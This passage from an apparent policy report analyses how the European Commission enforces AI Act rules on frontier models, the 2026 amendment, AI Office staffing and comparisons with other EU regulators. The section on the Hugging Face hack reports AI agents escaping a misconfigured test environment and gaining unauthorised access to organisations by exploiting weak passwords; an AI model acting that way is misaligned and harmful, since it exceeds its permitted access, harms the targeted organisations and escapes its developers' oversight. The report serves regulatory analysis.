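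If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk directly, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. It must consult the AI Board first, so the member states' representatives would know about the case. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can ask for stronger safeguards under Article 93. If the developer offers commitments instead, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter without a fine.

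The Commission can also go straight to a fine if it already has enough evidence that the developer broke the Act. It first sends the developer preliminary findings on what it thinks the developer did wrong, and considers the reply before deciding.

The maximum fine for this developer would be €600 million, or 3% of its €20 billion turnover in the preceding financial year. The alternative maximum of €15 million matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The choice of year could matter a good deal for frontier developers because they grow quickly. If this developer's turnover doubled to €40 billion and the Commission fined it a year later, the maximum would be €1.2 billion, assuming the "preceding" year is the one before the decision, as in EU competition law.

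The developer can challenge the fine in the EU's General Court, normally within two months and ten days, and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. A challenge doesn't automatically suspend the fine, but in competition cases the Commission usually accepts a bank guarantee instead of payment while the courts decide, which can take years.

National authorities have to act only if the developer refuses to pay the fine, in which case the Commission needs their help because it has no bailiffs. Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes the fine enforceable under the civil procedure of the country where the developer has assets. An authority designated by that country's government checks that the Commission's decision is authentic and attaches an enforcement order. The Commission can then ask the competent national body to seize money or property.

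The national authority can't reconsider whether the developer deserved the fine. Only the Court of Justice can suspend enforcement, although national courts can hear complaints about how officials carry it out. A government that refused to cooperate would break EU law, and the Commission could try to collect the fine in another country where the developer had assets.

| Stage | What the Commission does | Must a national authority act? |
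| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspicion (Article 90) | Decides whether to follow up an alert or complaint | No, though a national authority may ask the Commission to act |
| Request for information (Article 91) | Sends questions | No |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Tests the model or appoints experts | No, but the Commission must consult the AI Board |
| Measures (Article 93) | Requests safeguards or restrictions | No |
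| Preliminary findings and fine (Article 101) | Hears the developer and decides | No |
| Court review | Defends its decision | No, though governments may intervene on either side |
| Collection (Article 299 of the treaty) | Applies for enforcement | Yes, if the developer refuses to pay |

A developer with no assets in the EU would be a harder case, since American courts generally don't collect fines for foreign governments. The Commission would then have to rely on its power to restrict the model, which would hurt only a developer that wanted to keep its European customers.

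### The procedural rules of July 2026

The AI Act left many practical details of evaluations and fines to a later implementing act. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* supplied them on 20 July 2026. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers began, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

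Member states voted on these rules through the AI Committee. The preamble states that the measures are in accordance with the committee's opinion, which means the opinion was favourable. Member states therefore explicitly backed the way the Commission investigates developers, though the text doesn't identify which governments supported it. Member states have no vote on the use of the procedure in a particular case.

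The Commission can demand much more access than a customer has. Depending on the purpose of the evaluation, it can ask for the model's weights, source code, internal access and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. It may ask for every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. This access matters because the public version runs with its safeguards on. With the weights, an evaluator can find out what the model would do for someone who had stolen it and removed the safeguards.

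The Commission may also require the developer to disable logs that would reveal how the Commission used the model. Otherwise the developer could learn the Commission's tests and prepare its next model for them.

The Commission can have outside experts carry out the evaluation. It has to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with the developer, and whether the two had a contract at any point in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert on these grounds. The Commission can choose experts through an open call or a public procurement procedure, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

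The independence rules could be awkward to apply, because organisations that know how to test frontier models have often learned by working for the companies that build them. Panel members can help provide this expertise. The European Commission's published list includes Bengio, Anderljung and Samwald, who helped write the Code of Practice and know its requirements very well. But developers might object to having their compliance judged by people who helped write the Code.

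In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding that the developer broke the Act, meaning the evidence looks sufficient at first sight. It could, for example, keep the power-grid model off the European market while it investigated.

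A developer might challenge this power in court. The regulation is based on two articles of the Act that let the Commission set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fining proceedings, and neither mentions interim measures. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict models, so the regulation only explains how to do so quickly. The outcome would matter because an ordinary enforcement case could easily outlast a model's time at the frontier.

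After receiving preliminary findings, a developer has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission doesn't have to consider anything that arrives late. Three weeks is a short time to dispute the results of complex tests, but the Commission can set a longer period or grant an extension.

The Commission itself has much more time. It can impose a fine within five years of the conduct, and a request for information, a request for access or the opening of proceedings restarts the five years. The absolute limit is ten years, not counting time in court. For a breach that ended in July 2026, a request in October 2026 would extend the deadline from July 2031 to October 2031, and later steps could extend it to July 2036. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to enforce it, and that period also restarts if a member state acts at the Commission's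 request to collect the money.

### The Hugging Face hack

OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act after an agent built on two of its models hacked Hugging Face in mid-July 2026, according to reporting linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* explains that a testing partner, Irregular, had misconfigured an environment, which gave the models real internet access. The models then used fairly simple techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

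OpenAI's notification suggests that the duty to report serious incidents had some effect before the Commission could fine anyone for ignoring it. But OpenAI disclosed the hack publicly in July, so it had little to gain by not telling the Commission. An incident that nobody outside the company knew about would be a better test of the duty.

The Commission's first public reaction was cautious. Soares quotes the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, calling Europe's response "silence". Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) reported that senior Commission officials said on 31 July that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks. The Commission could not yet compel OpenAI to answer questions, but this does not explain why it said so little.

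The Commission's tone sharpened once it had its powers. In September a spokesman said it was high time for developers to put their affairs in order and get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). On 9 October the Commission convened the scientific panel for a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents. The panel also discussed the prospect of self-improving AI systems and whether people can still monitor the most advanced models.

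### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but this is almost certainly too late. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that the Office had sent requests to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen posted about them on LinkedIn the following weekend (*EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, The Star, 2026), which probably explains Mondaq's later date.

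The requests fell into two groups:

- About 10 companies with the most advanced models had to answer questions about safety and security, independent evaluation, and how they monitor the use of their models.
- About 20 others had to explain how they comply with copyright law and what data they used for training.

TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* attributes these numbers to Virkkunen. Mondaq instead reports that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions, but that figure probably covers both groups. According to Mondaq, the companies in the copyright group had not published a detailed summary of their training content or taken part in informal talks with the Office.

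The Commission did not name any recipients at first. Virkkunen later confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among them, and Kleine Zeitung's *KI-Wettlauf auf Kosten der Sicherheit?* also named Google. No large Chinese developer had signed the Code, so the Commission had begun to question companies that had never volunteered to follow its preferred standard.

Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". The title may mislead some companies. A company can ignore a "simple" request without penalty when the AI Office is supervising a finished AI system, but Mondaq warns that ignoring one about a general-purpose model can lead to a fine of up to the usual maximum.

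Virkkunen said the Commission had sent the companies guidance on external evaluations along with its requests for information, because such advanced models had become so difficult to assess. This is a small example of the Commission setting a standard without a vote. The Code requires outside testing but leaves much of the method open, and the Commission told the most important companies how it thought they should test. The guidance isn't binding, but a company that ignored it would know that the Commission might soon assess its answers.

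### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about their incidents, but the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this account to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European organisations, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments since. It received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek.

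Several news outlets described the October requests as an investigation, but in early December a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the matter who said the Commission planned to open proceedings that month or in January. There was still no publicly known fine, court challenge or evaluation under Article 92.

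The case may test how far the Commission's mandate extends. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and lawyers quoted in the press argue that this exemption covers the hacks. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* interpreted the Act differently, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

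This interpretation has an obvious weakness, because a company normally places a model on the market by supplying it to someone, and OpenAI did not supply anything to Hugging Face when its agent broke in. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to planned trials and does not describe an accidental escape well.

Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument, because its duty to assess and reduce systemic risks covers development as well as release and use. That duty would mean little if a company's test environment were exempt. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

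The answer may also differ from model to model. Stan reports that one of the two models was Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in Europe when it tested the model in July, the tests came after release, and the exemption would not obviously apply. The exemption would be easier to defend for a model that only OpenAI's staff had used.

Both companies could also argue that the Commission may not punish them for their incidents, which took place before it gained the power to fine them on 2 August 2026. Their safety duties had applied for a year by then. The Commission could avoid this dispute by focusing on weaknesses in their risk management that continued after that date, or on any misleading answers to its questions.

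In its guidelines, the Commission promises "increased trust" to signatories of the Code, including both companies, and says it will focus on checking whether they follow the Code, as the Future of Life Institute notes. The Commission might therefore build its case on the Code's requirements for loss of control and cyberattacks. That would show other signatories how seriously it takes commitments that companies can largely interpret for themselves.

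If the EU's courts accepted the broad version of the research exemption, the Commission could not get around the ruling by issuing guidelines or bringing a case against a different developer. The EU would have to amend the Act to extend the Commission's mandate to testing before release, and that needs the Council's approval. The first major case could therefore show that the Commission needs new backing from governments to address one of the risks it worries about most.

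Enforcement may be as difficult politically as it is legally. Bloomberg warned that formal proceedings could increase tensions with the United States. When the Commission announced a fine against Google under another digital law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said that it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares.

European governments have given the Commission some general encouragement. In October, during Ireland's presidency of the Council, a conference in Dublin adopted a declaration on trustworthy, safe and sovereign AI. As Kleine Zeitung describes it, the declaration concerns Europe's aims for AI and doesn't endorse action against any developer. Governments could support it and still object to a fine that led to American tariffs.

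### Access to restricted models

In spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos raised the question of whether EU authorities could examine powerful models that a developer offers only to selected users. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to the model. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that access would become mandatory "where necessary" once enforcement powers began in August.

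An offer to ENISA doesn't show that the AI Office tested Mythos, because ENISA advises on cybersecurity and supports the Commission but doesn't enforce the AI Act's rules on models. In September the Commission said it was building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, but it declined to give details about particular models. It is also unclear whether any member state's agency had received access to a restricted model.

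The Commission's December statement suggests that it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic only requests for information. If so, it had not yet used its power to demand access to their models. Any access it had by then was probably voluntary, so the companies could still choose which version to provide and on what conditions.

Compulsory access also has limits, because the Act applies only to models on the EU market. A company that gives a new model only to selected American customers could argue that the model is outside the Commission's reach. Giving even one European customer restricted access would weaken that argument, because supplying a model for commercial use can count as placing it on the market even if it is free. Regulators may therefore find it hardest to demand access to the models they most want to see before a wide release.

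### Whether the AI Office has enough staff

In July 2026, 36 people were already working in the AI Office unit that evaluates models. Another 38 posts were only proposed and still depended on the 2027 budget, although AP reported that month that the EU was "now expanding" the Office with 38 more people.

According to Soares, the Office's existing staff numbered 145 in six teams, with 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Virkkunen had said in June that the safety unit had more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds. The small difference probably reflects different dates or ways of counting.

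If about 10 companies develop the most advanced models, the safety team has roughly four people for each. These staff have to read risk assessments, follow incidents, prepare evaluations and keep up with new models. They can call on the 60 panel members and on Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who is the Office's lead scientific adviser. But most panel members have jobs in universities or research organisations, so they can't replace full-time inspectors.

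According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain found the Office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The safety and compliance teams together had 72 people in July. Even if the EU funded all 38 new posts and everyone in both teams worked on these models, the total would be 110.

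More staff would not solve every problem. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that occasional checks are not enough to oversee agents that can act independently and change their behaviour over time. The summer's hacks support this concern. An evaluation before or after the tests might have missed what the agents did during them, and a regulator would have needed continuous information from the companies to intervene in time.

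The Office could ask for such information. The July regulation provides for developers to share data with the Commission in real time and lets the Commission decide how and for how long. Someone would still have to watch the data and recognise an attack. If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, its existing staff will probably have to run both cases while still supervising other developers.

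## What member states changed in the 2026 amendment

The 2026 amendment of the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, was governments' best chance so far to take back the Commission's powers over frontier models. The Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025, and over the next seven months the Council and the Parliament left the rules on frontier models almost unchanged. They extended the Commission's powers over finished AI systems but kept several sensitive kinds under national supervision.

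### From the proposal to the final text

The Commission mainly wanted to delay the rules on high-risk applications, but it also proposed a larger role for the AI Office. Under the 2024 Act, the Office could supervise an AI system if the same company had built both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. The Commission wanted the Office to be the sole supervisor of these systems and of AI systems on very large online platforms and search engines. It planned to set out the Office's enforcement powers over them in a later implementing act.

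Governments questioned whether the Office would be independent enough. In the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), a presentation from December, the Commission answered that the independence requirements for national authorities didn't apply to the Office, and that the Office didn't need to become an agency. It also argued that central supervision would take 53 people at the Office, compared with 117 across the member states. It planned to move 15 existing staff into these roles. That leaves 38 new posts, the same number the Commission has proposed for the Office, so the new staff may be meant more for chatbots and online platforms than for frontier models.

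Several governments opposed central enforcement because they thought it would undermine national regulators, according to MLex's *Can EU plans to centralize AI law enforcement endure pushback*, which mentions Italy and Germany in this context. Two German members of the European Parliament were more favourable in Tech Policy Press' *What's Driving the EU's AI Act Shakeup*. The conservative Andreas Schwab called a stronger AI Office an important step towards supervising the most capable models, and the Green Alexandra Geese thought centralisation could help enforcement.

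Cyprus held the Council presidency from January 2026 and wrote three compromise drafts, each of which left more to national authorities:

- In January it excluded AI systems in critical infrastructure from the Office's supervision. It also wrote the Office's enforcement powers into the Act itself, as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2026) explains.
- In February it excluded companies that only use an AI system, and gave national authorities a bigger role in decisions that affect their markets. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026) also describes a procedure for handing nationally sensitive cases to national authorities, which is not in the final law.
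- In March it added exceptions for law enforcement, border management, courts and financial institutions, according to a later note with the same title, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026).

The member states' ambassadors approved the Council's position on 13 March. Agence Europe's *EU27 approve negotiating mandate for revision of AI Act* reported that the position curbed the Commission's ambitions.

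The Parliament adopted its own position on 26 March. Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* reported that both institutions would let the Office supervise systems built by companies in the same group as the model's developer. Both wanted exceptions for national authorities, and the Parliament wanted the Office to be guaranteed adequate staff, money and technology. In the final law the exceptions apply only to systems, although Inside Privacy describes them as limits on the Office's power over models.

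The European Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*. The Parliament approved it on 16 June. Two right-wing groups had tabled 14 amendments, but the European Parliament and Council record shows that none passed.

| Subject | Commission's proposal | Council's position | Final law |
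| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Systems built by the model's own developer | AI Office supervises, except for products under EU safety laws | Adds exceptions for critical infrastructure, police, borders, courts and finance | Keeps the Council's exceptions |
| Systems built by another company in the same group | Not covered | AI Office supervises | AI Office supervises |
| Office's enforcement powers over systems | Left to an implementing act | Written into the Act | Written into the Act |
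| Adequate resources for the Office | No legal duty | No legal duty | Legal duty, subject to the EU budget |
| Start of the delayed high-risk rules | When the Commission confirms that guidance is ready, with final deadlines | Fixed dates | Fixed dates |

### Who judges a code of practice

The Act has a chapter on general-purpose models, and the amendment changed only one paragraph of it, Article 56(6), which concerns codes of practice.

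The AI Office and the AI Board used to assess together whether a code covers developers' duties. Now the Commission alone makes this assessment and publishes it, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board". EU law uses the same phrase for advisory committees, whose opinions the Commission doesn't have to follow. If the Board thought a new code was too weak, the Commission could still find it adequate, though it would probably have to give good reasons.

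This change reduces the member states' formal role in assessing codes on frontier models. In January, the Cypriot presidency had proposed giving the Board a say in assessing codes on the labelling of AI-generated content, so that member states would be sufficiently involved. The final law has the same wording for both kinds of code, but the Board previously shared the assessment with the Office only for codes on frontier models.

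The amendment also removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice "general validity" across the EU through an implementing act, which would have needed a committee vote. In recital 41, the European Parliament and Council justify this partly on the grounds that codes carry no presumption of conformity, which would require a regulator to assume that a company following the code complies with the law unless there is evidence that it doesn't.

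The Commission never had to hold a vote, since developers could already rely on the Code without one, so removing the power did not free it from a required step. The Commission did lose a possible way to strengthen the Code, but it is unclear how much "general validity" would have strengthened it. Approval might have given the Code some force against developers that had not signed, or it might only have confirmed that companies anywhere in the EU could rely on it.

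The amendment left Article 56(9) unchanged, so the Commission can still impose binding common rules, with a committee vote, if it finds the Code inadequate. This condition could make it hard to extend rules the Commission likes to companies that haven't signed the Code. For example, it couldn't use Article 56(9) to impose the Code's rules on outside testing on Meta, which refused to sign, while it considered the Code adequate. It would have to find the Code inadequate, perhaps because newer models posed risks that the Code didn't cover, and then copy the testing rules into an implementing act. Until then, it could only take action against Meta for breaking the Act itself.

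The member states gained a little influence over guidelines. Under the amended Article 96(1), the Commission must involve the Board when it issues guidelines on applying the Act. Involving the Board was previously optional. The Board still has no vote on the guidelines.

### More power over AI systems

The largest change to the AI Office's powers is in Article 75, which concerns AI systems. The Commission's exclusive power over models comes from Article 88, which the amendment didn't change. The same company may have to deal with both articles. Suppose Google uses its Gemini model in three ways:

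| Product | Who supervises the product | Who supervises the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google sells a chatbot built on Gemini | AI Office | AI Office |
| Google sells a safety system for power grids built on Gemini | National authority, because of the exception for critical infrastructure | AI Office |
| An unrelated Italian company sells a recruitment tool built on Gemini | Italian authority | AI Office |

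The other exceptions cover AI in products under EU safety laws, such as medical devices, and certain systems for the administration of justice. National authorities also keep supervising systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions in the areas the Act already assigns to them. The Office does supervise AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, even if another company built the underlying model.

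The Office must keep national authorities informed about the systems it supervises. Before restricting a system or removing it from a national market, the Office must notify the authority responsible for that market. It must also tell the local authority before inspecting a company's premises, and send that authority a copy of any request for information.

A national authority that has good reason to suspect a breach can ask the Office to investigate. The Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months, either announcing that it will use its powers or explaining why it won't. The authority has to send the request through its country's single contact point, which could be a problem for governments that have been slow to designate one.

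National authorities have no veto under these rules, but the Office may need their help with an inspection. Under Article 75a, the Office's staff can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its employees. If the company resists, the national authority must help the staff get in, with the police if necessary.

In countries that require a judge's permission for such an inspection, the Office has to apply for it. The judge can check that the use of force is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but can't demand the Office's case file or decide whether the investigation is necessary. Only the Court of Justice can review whether the Office's decision is lawful. National officials therefore have to take part in a contested inspection, but the law gives them few grounds to refuse.

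Articles 75b and 75c let the Office accept binding commitments from a company, fine it, or impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover until it complies. If the Office used turnover, the maximum penalty for a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion would be about €2.7 million a day.

The Office can't use Article 75a to inspect a company solely over its model. But most frontier developers sell chatbots built on their own models, so an investigation of a chatbot could let the Office's staff enter a developer's European offices. They may use the information they collect only for the purposes of the AI Act, which seem broad enough to include the rules on models. However, they can enter premises only in the EU, and most frontier developers do much of their training and testing elsewhere.

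The new powers over systems took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, the same day as the Commission's enforcement powers over models.

### What governments delayed and what they left alone

The Danish presidency led the first talks in late 2025 and began by asking governments whether they agreed that the Act's timelines needed extending, according to the European Parliament and Council file on the amendment. The final law postpones the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Governments have an extra year, until August 2027, to set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test AI systems under official supervision. Providers of generative AI systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output as AI-generated.

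Governments removed the Commission's proposed power to bring the high-risk rules into force early. Under the proposal, the rules would have started to apply within 6 or 12 months of the Commission confirming that enough standards and guidance were available, and the dates in the final law would have been only the latest possible ones. The Council made those dates fixed so that companies could plan, and Denmark and Ireland both supported this in written comments.

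For frontier models, however, governments kept the duties in Articles 53 and 55, the Commission's powers to investigate and fine developers, and the date when those powers began.

They also kept the compute threshold, even though France and Germany had wanted a higher one, and kept the Commission's power to change it. This was probably deliberate, because they rewrote parts of Article 97, which lists the Commission's delegated powers, to add two new ones. They restated the power over the threshold without changes, when they could have removed it or shortened its duration.

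### How much support this implies

The amendment is more recent evidence of explicit backing than the vote on the original Act. In June 2026 the Council adopted a text that recognises the Commission's exclusive competence over general-purpose models and calls the AI Office's role important. Governments also gave the Office exclusive supervision of many AI systems, which they probably would not have done if they thought it was badly misusing its powers over models.

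The exceptions suggest where governments are less willing to trust a central supervisor. Governments kept control over infrastructure and several areas where the state uses AI, such as policing and border control. The final law adds no similar exception for frontier models beyond the Act's existing exclusion of purely military and security systems, though one might have expected governments to ask for one because frontier models also matter for national security.

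Member states left the rules on models unchanged, but this is weaker evidence of support because a dispute about frontier models could have delayed the whole amendment. Without an amendment by 2 August 2026, many of the high-risk rules would have started to apply before companies had the standards they needed. In the European Parliament and Council file of comments from 21 governments, Finland objected to adding new subjects because of the risk of delay, and Denmark wanted a targeted extension of deadlines to remain the main aim.

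But the timetable can't fully explain why governments left these rules alone, since they added other subjects they cared about. Spain proposed a new ban on AI systems that generate sexual material without consent, and the final law contains one. Ten governments, including Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, asked for clearer rules on how the AI Act overlaps with machinery law, according to Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules*. The final law puts AI in machinery mainly under machinery law. If these governments had been equally unhappy with the Commission's supervision of models, they could have tried to change it.

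Governments would have found it harder to succeed in limiting the Commission's powers over models, however. At first reading, the Council needs unanimity to amend a Commission proposal against the Commission's wishes, and the Parliament has to agree to the final text. A majority of governments could therefore have wanted such limits but decided it wasn't worth trying.

As with the original Act, a vote on the whole package reveals little about individual governments' views. Some may have accepted the Office's new powers to get the high-risk rules delayed. The disagreements that sources attribute to particular governments often concern other subjects. For example, Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* describes a dispute about who should be responsible for teaching staff to use AI, with Austria, Poland and Bulgaria on one side and Malta, Belgium, Spain and France on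 the other.

The timing also limits the evidence. The Council adopted the amendment on 29 June 2026, before the Commission could fine a frontier model developer and before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Governments were judging powers the Commission had not yet used. The hack might have made them more supportive of central supervision, while a large fine against an American developer could make them less so.

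Member states may soon get another chance to change the Act. Digital Watch reported that the Digital Fitness Check, the Commission's planned review of EU digital laws, could lead to broader deregulation. If the Commission then proposes further changes to the AI Act, governments will be able to judge how it has used its powers to supervise frontier models.

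## How other EU regulators have fared without state backing

By December 2026 the Commission had been able to punish frontier developers for only four months, too short to show how governments react when it makes an unpopular decision. EU regulators of pesticides, personal data, online platforms and banks have been making such decisions for years. Some need governments to vote, some rely on national authorities to do the work, and others can act almost alone.

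### Glyphosate and genetically modified crops

The Commission decides whether weedkillers sold in the EU may contain glyphosate, a widely used and heavily disputed chemical. It uses the same committee procedure it would use to set binding common rules for frontier models. National authorities then decide which finished products to allow.

Governments explicitly backed glyphosate in November 2017, when 18 states with 65.71% of the EU population, just above the 65% minimum, voted to renew its approval for five years (European Commission, 2017). The Commission had originally wanted 15 years. Three governments had abstained earlier that month because they wanted a longer renewal, but they accepted five years as a compromise.

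That majority did not last. Agence Europe's *European Commission will extend authorisation of glyphosate for one year* reported that governments neither supported nor rejected a one-year extension in November 2022, so the Commission adopted it alone. In 2023 the Commission proposed extending the authorisation by ten more years, and both the first committee and the appeal committee gave no opinion.

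| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Supporters' share of population |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2017, appeal committee | 18 | 9 | 1 | 65.7% |
| 13 October 2023, first committee | 18 | 3 | 6 | 55.0% |
| 16 November 2023, appeal committee | 17 | 3 | 7 | About 42% |

The October figures come from FoodIngredientsFirst's *EU glyphosate reauthorization faces roadblock as key countries abstain from vote*, which mislabels the population share as a share of member states. *I very much regret this*, an article on the campaign site GMWatch, reported that only Italy changed its position in November, from support to abstention.

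Far fewer governments opposed renewing glyphosate's approval in 2023 than in 2017. The 2023 proposal failed to get a qualified majority because large countries, including Germany and France, abstained, but the renewal went ahead anyway. The German agriculture minister then publicly regretted the renewal, although his government had not voted against it.

France had wanted seven years, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission to authorise glyphosate for a further 10 years*. France has about 15% of the EU's population, so its vote would have raised the October supporters' share to about 70%. The Commission could probably have won a majority then by offering seven years, if none of its existing supporters had objected. But it had less reason to bargain because it could adopt its own text after a deadlock.

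The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/2660*, adopted on 28 November 2023, approved glyphosate until 15 December 2033. The Commission had to decide before the existing approval expired in mid-December. In a statement reproduced by the University of Reading, it stressed that national governments could still restrict glyphosate products if their risk assessments justified it.

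Six environmental groups then challenged the ten-year renewal in court, according to PAN Europe's *Next step*. In November 2025 the General Court ruled on the earlier temporary extensions of approval for glyphosate and two other substances. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the EU, the Commission should have confirmed that the applicants had not contributed to the delays that made the extensions necessary. A deadlock among governments had let the Commission act, but the courts could still review its decision.

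Genetically modified (GM) crops caused a longer conflict. Up to 2015, the Commission granted every authorisation for GM food and feed under a 2003 EU law without a supporting opinion from governments. Growing these crops in Europe was more controversial. In 2010 the Commission approved Amflora, a potato designed to produce industrial starch, after governments had failed to agree. Hungary challenged the approval, and in 2013 the General Court annulled it because the Commission had amended its drafts without returning them to the committees.

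In February 2014, 19 of the then 28 governments opposed a GM maize called 1507 and only five supported it. The opponents still fell short of a qualified majority, so the rules at the time required the Commission to approve the maize, but it let the application stall. The Commission had the legal power to act and did not use it, which is a rare visible example of the caution that intergovernmentalists expect.

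EU governments and the European Parliament changed the law in 2015 so that each country could ban the cultivation of genetically modified (GM) crops for reasons such as land use or agricultural policy, even if EU scientists considered the crop safe. Seventeen countries and several regions had used this option by the October deadline. The Commission kept its power to approve GM crops, but its approval no longer allowed farmers to grow them on most of the EU's farmland.

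The Commission also tried to make governments take more responsibility. Its 2017 reform proposal would have ignored abstentions when counting votes in the appeal committee and published each government's vote. Under that rule, the 2023 glyphosate renewal would have passed easily, because 17 of the 20 countries that voted were in favour, and they represented over 90% of the 20 countries' combined population. But the proposal had not become law by then, and governments that could abstain and blame the Commission had little to gain from it.

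A common rule on frontier models would go through the same committees, but the politics might be very different. When governments abstain on glyphosate, the product stays on sale, which suits its manufacturer. A rule requiring expensive tests would hurt developers, who would probably press governments to vote against it. National opt-outs would also work badly for AI, because a government can keep out a maize variety much more easily than a model people use over the internet.

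### Data protection

Explicit backing for a law does not guarantee quick enforcement. Every government except Austria's voted for the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, but regulators were slow for years to enforce it against large technology companies.

The GDPR gives the lead in a cross-border case to the data protection authority of the country where the company has its main European office. Ireland leads cases against Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok, and Luxembourg leads cases against Amazon. The European Data Protection Board, where all the national authorities sit, can't open a case against a company. It can settle a dispute, normally by a two-thirds vote, if other authorities object to the lead authority's draft decision.

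This left much of the EU's enforcement to one authority in Ireland, a country that depends heavily on American technology companies for jobs and tax. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, found that Ireland had yet to resolve 98% of the 164 major cases other authorities had referred to it. The cases were complex, so the backlog doesn't prove that Ireland was protecting the companies. But authorities elsewhere could do little to speed up the cases.

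Other national data protection authorities could object once Ireland had drafted a decision, and their objections sometimes led to much larger fines. Ireland opened a case against WhatsApp in December 2018 and two years later proposed a fine of €30–50 million. Eight authorities objected, and after the European Data Protection Board ruled on the dispute, Ireland fined WhatsApp €225 million in September 2021. In a case about Meta's transfers of personal data to the United States, Ireland proposed no fine. The Board insisted on one, and in May 2023 Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion, nearly ten years after the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems first complained.

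The relationship became bad enough that the Irish authority sued the Board for ordering it to investigate Meta further. It lost in January 2025.

In November 2025 the EU adopted a reform of GDPR procedure that will normally give authorities 15 months to investigate a cross-border case, and 12 more if it is especially complex. The reform keeps the system of lead authorities and applies from April 2027, almost nine years after the GDPR took effect.

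If the AI Act had copied the GDPR's system, Ireland would probably supervise OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and France would supervise Mistral. Governments avoided that by giving the Commission sole responsibility for general-purpose models. The GDPR's record is good evidence that central enforcement can be faster than relying on the national authority closest to a company, though it can't show that the Commission will be fast.

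National enforcement might not have avoided a dispute with Washington either. *Europe Has Been Cashing in on American Tech* (2026), an article on the conservative American site RedState, cites Ireland's fines on Meta and TikTok as examples of what "Brussels" does to foreign platforms.

### The Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act

The Commission enforces two digital laws directly against large companies, many of which also develop frontier AI. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) limits how the most powerful platforms treat rivals and business customers. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms and online marketplaces to assess and reduce risks such as scams and dangerous products.

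The Commission is the DMA's sole enforcer, as Wolters Kluwer's *Harmonised in Theory, Fragmented in Practice* explains, although an Italian authority has tested this by acting against Google in parallel. The Commission must consult a committee of member states before it finds a company in breach, but the committee's opinion isn't binding. The AI Act doesn't require the Commission to consult such a committee before imposing a fine.

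By early December 2026 the Commission had fined six companies a total of €2.46 billion under the two laws.

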